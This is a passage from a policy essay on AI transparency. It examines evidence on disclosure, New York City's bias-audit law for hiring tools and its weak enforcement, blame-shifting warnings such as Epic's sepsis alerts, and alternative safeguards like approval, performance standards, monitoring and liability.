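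Hospital report cards had a worse side effect. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined what happened after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but surgeons and hospitals also began to avoid the sickest patients. Overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among those who were already very ill.

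Publishing death rates can tempt surgeons to turn away high-risk patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 1% without any improvement in the surgery. States can adjust the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that the adjustment misses. An AI provider can similarly raise a published accuracy figure by leaving blurred scans or unusual CVs out of the test, so a disclosure rule has to specify the test cases as well as the metric.

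Transparency may also protect people if experts read what is disclosed. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people with the ability and motivation to question it. Published claims give such an audience specific statements to question. For example, Texas could act against Pieces Technologies because the company had advertised a specific error rate.

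For AI, the evidence on both routes is thin. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed it in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. They found 21 empirical studies and 37 proposed methods of documenting AI, only eight of which came with empirical evidence to guide their design or use. They looked for evidence that documentation informs the people who use a system next, helps teams work together, makes developers think about ethics, and improves development in general. The evidence was mixed, though somewhat better for the last benefit.

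In one study of 23 people, those who received a document about a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, but participants with and without the document found it hard to plan what to do about them. Writing a document should make developers confront a system's weaknesses, but some copied text from earlier projects or left difficult questions blank. Others may have kept their worries out of the record for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Employers seldom reward this work, and the people who do it are often not the ones who benefit.

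Winecoff and Bogen make a stronger claim about audits, which they think require documentation. But most of their evidence comes from inside organisations that develop AI, so it can't establish whether outside readers make providers improve.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has come closest to testing disclosure without strong enforcement. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023 and covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in results by sex and race, publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

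The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The city was counting on candidates to avoid employers with poor results, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

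Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers ended up with audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, two of which had since removed them (Columbia News Service, *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

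Nobody knows how many of the employers that published no audit broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while only one has to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered questions from Wright and colleagues said it didn't. The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether it reflects a violation or an exemption.

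The exemption also means that candidates can't treat an employer's silence as a warning. Economists argue that when buyers can verify quality and publishing it costs nothing, the best sellers publish first. The next best then have to publish too, or buyers will assume they are worse than they are, and eventually only the worst stay silent. Candidates in New York couldn't reason this way, because a silent employer might have had no automated tool at all.

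Publishing also carried a legal risk. An employer that posted a low ratio gave evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination, and some auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. If publishing a poor result raised the chance of a million-dollar claim by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $20,000, and not publishing would be cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine was above about 3.7% (20,000/547,500). The two-point increase is invented, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received no complaints by September 2024, so the real chance of a fine was probably close to zero.

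In the audits that employers did publish, Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Both results can be true because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. If each ratio has a 2.3% chance of being low (9/386), an audit with 30 ratios has an about even chance of containing at least one low ratio (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50).

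The later review also found that candidates couldn't tell from many of the audits whether the employer's use of the tool disadvantages people like them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may contain little or no data from the employer that posted it. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one set of test data consisted of scores from a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing.

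Missing data can greatly change the result. If the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 30 applicants whose sex was not recorded, and all 30 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/130 to 70/130, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.62 to 1.08. Using this extreme assumption for each group in turn, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

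The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

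*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for DCI, which carries out these bias audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up its own way of looking for violations. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to look for violations itself, but the Comptroller concluded that it did.

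Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose early focus includes decisions made by algorithms. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

New York had the critical audience that supporters of disclosure want. Academics and civil rights researchers found the audits and criticized them in detail, and the department chose the 32 companies it reviewed from their lists. But no authority acted on what they found, and no rule defined an unacceptable result. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if every employer published a sound audit, because so few did.

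The law did have some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law's most likely benefit is to make employers measure and discuss what their tools do. It is unknown whether discrimination fell. A candidate who avoids an automated tool may face a recruiter who is more biased than the tool, and no law requires employers to publish an impact ratio for recruiters.

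### When a warning shifts the blame

A warning can determine who takes the blame when something goes wrong. A provider that has warned a hospital about a danger can argue that the hospital accepted the risk, and the hospital can forward the warning to its nurses and argue the same about them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the person closest to an accident can absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A nurse can be blamed for following a wrong alert or for ignoring a correct one. With about 24 false alerts for every true one, even careful nurses will sometimes make one of these mistakes.

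Shifting responsibility to the person warned is fair if they got the warning in time, could act on it, and were better placed than the provider to prevent the harm. The warning about sepsis scores in the first hour of care doesn't meet the last condition. If those scores do more harm than good, Epic could withhold them at all 731 hospitals with one software change. Blaming a nurse for forgetting a printed warning would be unfair, and the hospital should share the blame with the provider.

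Epic has good reason to tell hospitals to choose the alert threshold locally, because it can't know how many false alarms a ward in Georgia has the staff to handle. A hospital that ignores this instruction and keeps the suggested threshold deserves most of the blame for the result.

New York's law on hiring tools shows how a law can assign a duty to the wrong party, in this case employers. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the model's workings or training data. The city chose employers partly because it has no power over providers based elsewhere.

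Product liability law limits this kind of shift. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, generally requires a manufacturer to adopt a safer design when it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. According to its recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

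### Safeguards that do not depend on the reader

*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges policymakers to decide which problems need a meaningful response and what kind would help. For AI, the main alternatives to disclosure suit different harms, and all of them need documents.

| Safeguard | Harm it suits | Example | Documents it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Harm that depends on local conditions, where the reader can act | An alert threshold that doesn't suit a hospital's patients | The disclosure itself |
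| Approval before sale | Severe harm that tests can reveal in advance | A diagnostic tool that misses cancers | Intended use, test results, planned changes |
| Performance standard | Harm with an agreed measure | A hiring tool that selects one group far less often | Definition of the measure, test data, size of each group |
| Restriction on use | Harm that remains even if the system works well, or that nobody can test for | Emotion recognition on employees | Permitted uses, a record of where the system runs |
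| Monitoring after release | Rare errors, and harm from updates or changing conditions | A summary tool that occasionally leaves out an allergy | Version numbers, logs, error reports |
| Liability | Serious harm to someone who can trace the cause | A patient injured by a wrong dose | Instructions, logs, a record of who changed what |

Requiring approval before sale shifts the job of reading transparency documents to a regulator with expertise and the power to refuse. The regulator has to know the intended use, because a model can be safe for one purpose and unsafe for another. Approval can't replace local testing, since the right alert threshold varies between hospitals. It is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no fixed use to approve.

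A performance standard would fill the most obvious gap in New York's law. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. The standard would need a rule for small groups, because chance alone can produce a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants and treats every group alike. In a group of 20, there is a 13% chance that fewer than eight advance, which would put the group's ratio below 0.8. In a group of 200, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is about 0.2%. For a similar reason, New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these groups are often Indigenous applicants, who then get no protection from the audit. Pooling several years of one employer's data would be better than leaving them out.

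Restrictions on use are appropriate when better performance would not remove the objection. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools however accurate it is, except for medical or safety reasons. Deployers can also restrict use, for example by switching off a sepsis model in intensive care instead of relying on a label. But if the provider doesn't document unsuitable uses, the hospital has to discover them itself.

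Monitoring after release can reveal errors too rare for any single deployer to notice. If a tool makes a dangerous error for one patient in 10,000, a hospital that treats 5,000 patients a year will see one every two years on average and may take it for bad luck. Across 731 such hospitals, there would be about 365 a year. Someone has to collect the reports, which are of little use unless hospitals define the error the same way and record which version of the tool they used. Monitoring also detects errors only after patients have begun to be harmed, so it is a poor main safeguard against fatal ones.

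Liability leaves the choice of precautions to companies and makes them pay if they choose badly. It works best when the injured person knows what happened and can prove it. To help with proof, the EU directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and requires them to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But a company that kept no logs has little to disclose, so liability depends on the record-keeping duties in other laws.

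The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination, so a rejected job applicant has to use other laws. In the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), federal agencies declared that existing law applies to automated systems and that opacity makes it harder to know whether a system is fair. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, which impact ratios reveal. Applicants can still sue, but a rejection letter rarely gives them reason to suspect discrimination. Disclosure makes legal action possible in practice, because a published audit gives applicants and their lawyers evidence of a pattern that no single applicant could see.
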